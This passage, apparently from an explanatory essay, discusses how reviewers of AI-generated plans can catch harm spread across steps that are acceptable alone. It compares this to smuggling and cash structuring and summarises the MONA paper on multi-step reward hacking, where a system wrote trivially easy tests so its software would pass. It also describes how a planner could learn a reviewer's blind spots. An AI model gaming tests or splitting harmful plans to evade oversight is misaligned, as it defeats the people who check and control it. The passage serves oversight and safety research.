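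The test doesn't measure how well anyone detects splitting, because each planted command was dangerous by itself. To measure that, a tester would have to plant several steps that are acceptable alone but together produce an outcome on the company's forbidden list. Some test plans should place those steps next to each other and others 100 steps apart, since a reviewer may forget older approvals. The tester should also include similar plans without the dangerous combination, because a reviewer who refuses both kinds equally often is being strict rather than detecting the combination.

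### What a reviewer can demand that customs officers could not

A company that runs an AI system can refuse to let the system start until it has submitted the whole plan, whereas customs officers in Malaysia could not require Khan's network to hand over its other orders, its drawings or the name of its customer. The company can also record every step and rehearse parts of the plan in a simulation. It can pause the work if something looks wrong halfway through, while governments could not recall the centrifuge parts that had already reached Libya.

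People also seem to review whole plans more critically than single steps. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they find more dangers in plans, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a different one, and many permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval. But a reviewer who approves 97 percent of requests may well have stopped reading them, and a reviewer who rejects 39 percent of plans is less likely to have stopped reading.

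Having the whole plan at the start helps less when the plan changes. The system may have to replace later steps, because they often depend on the results of earlier ones. If it replaces 20 of the 200 steps, the reviewer has only 20 new steps to read, but these create 3,790 new pairs, nearly all of them between a new step and an old one. The company should therefore repeat the check on the whole plan after each substantial change. Otherwise a series of small amendments could turn an acceptable plan into one that the reviewer would have refused.

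A plan that leaves out detail also gives the reviewer less control than it seems to. The step "Connect the warehouse to the payment system" might take 50 separate actions that the reviewer has not seen. The company can require more detail for steps that involve money or access, and can compare the system's actions with the approved step while the system works.

### Harm that nobody has described

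Governments at least knew what a centrifuge was, so someone with enough records could have compared the orders of Khan's network with a parts list and identified the plant.

The reviewer of a very capable AI system may have no parts list to check a plan against. The system might propose a new chemical process, financial arrangement or piece of software with a harmful effect that no one has thought of. Complete records would not be enough, because the reviewer would not know what to look for in them. Spera's program would have no rule to apply, and the list of 20 unacceptable outcomes might not include that effect.

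*MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difficulty with a game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and the AI program AlphaGo. Top players at first took one of AlphaGo's moves for a blunder, and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so everyone could eventually see that the move was good. A company's plan often has no such test, so reviewers who don't understand a step may not know whether it is brilliant or harmful even after the system has carried it out.

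Refusing every step that reviewers don't understand would block many harmful plans but also some very good ones. How much this loss matters depends on the work. A company that wants a warehouse can do well with an ordinary plan that everyone understands. In medical research, an unfamiliar idea may be the main reason for using the system. A research company might therefore allow unfamiliar steps as long as they are small and reversible, and wait for results before allowing the next ones.

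The harm may also arise without any intent to evade review. Bank customers who split cash and members of Khan's network often showed signs of hiding something. An AI system that fails to detect the combined effect of steps 31, 88 and 140 will show no such signs, so a reviewer won't find the harm by looking for concealment.

Unlike a prosecutor in a structuring case, who has to prove intent, a reviewer can refuse the warehouse plan because of what it would allow, without deciding whether the system meant to allow it. Intent still matters after the refusal. If the combination was an accident, changing one step may be enough, but if the system was seeking the power to make payments, the company has reason to distrust its other plans too.

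### A planner that learns what passes

Smugglers risk prison while they learn from experience how to get past a check. An AI system can learn this without risk in training, where its developer may run it through thousands of tasks and reinforce whatever earns a high score. If plans score well when a reviewer approves them and the results look good, training will favour plans that pass review. Some will pass because they are good, and others because the reviewer looks at the steps separately and misses what they do together. This can happen even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

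Farquhar and colleagues call the general problem multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the developer did not want. It is multi-step when at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the score.

In one experiment, researchers had an AI system write tests for a piece of software and then write the software. It earned points for correct tests and for software that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any program would pass. Each step met its own standard and the system's scores rose, but its software did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

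Ordinary training produces this result because it rewards a step for everything that follows from it:

score for a step = points now + points expected from all later steps.

Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, whether easy or thorough, and software that passes them earns 10. If the system always passes easy tests but passes thorough ones only 60 percent of the time, easy tests earn it 1 + 10 = 11 points and thorough ones earn it 1 + 6 = 7 on average, so training will favour the easy tests.

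Farquhar and colleagues' method, called MONA, replaces the later points with an overseer's judgment:

score for a step = points now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how the later steps turn out. If the overseer gives 3 points to thorough tests and none to easy ones, thorough tests earn 4 points in total and easy ones earn 1. The system no longer gains anything at the first step by making the second step easier. In the experiment, systems trained this way earned lower scores than the others but wrote software that worked much better. The method also prevented unwanted strategies in simulated loan decisions and in a simple game on a grid.

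These were small experiments, two of them with only two steps, so they are weak evidence about a 200-step plan. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the method. It does not help when a single step is harmful and the overseer approves of it anyway. The system still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a step is useful. The method cannot remove a tendency that the system acquired in some other way. It may also prevent the system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

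OpenAI has faced this danger in practice. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, and that a model can learn the blind spots of an approval system. It also describes how the company came to monitor a model's whole sequence of actions.

A developer can also keep some reviewers and test plans out of training, so that the planner cannot learn what passes them. Anthropic did something similar with its automated check. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, gave Anthropic one set of simulated attacks to use in improving the check and held back another. The improved check caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. Because Anthropic had never seen the second set, the improvement could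 not have come from memorising the answers. The same precaution would work for a planner only while the reviewers remain separate from training. If the developer retrains the planner every time one of them refuses a plan, the refusals become training data, and the planner can begin to learn what that reviewer misses.
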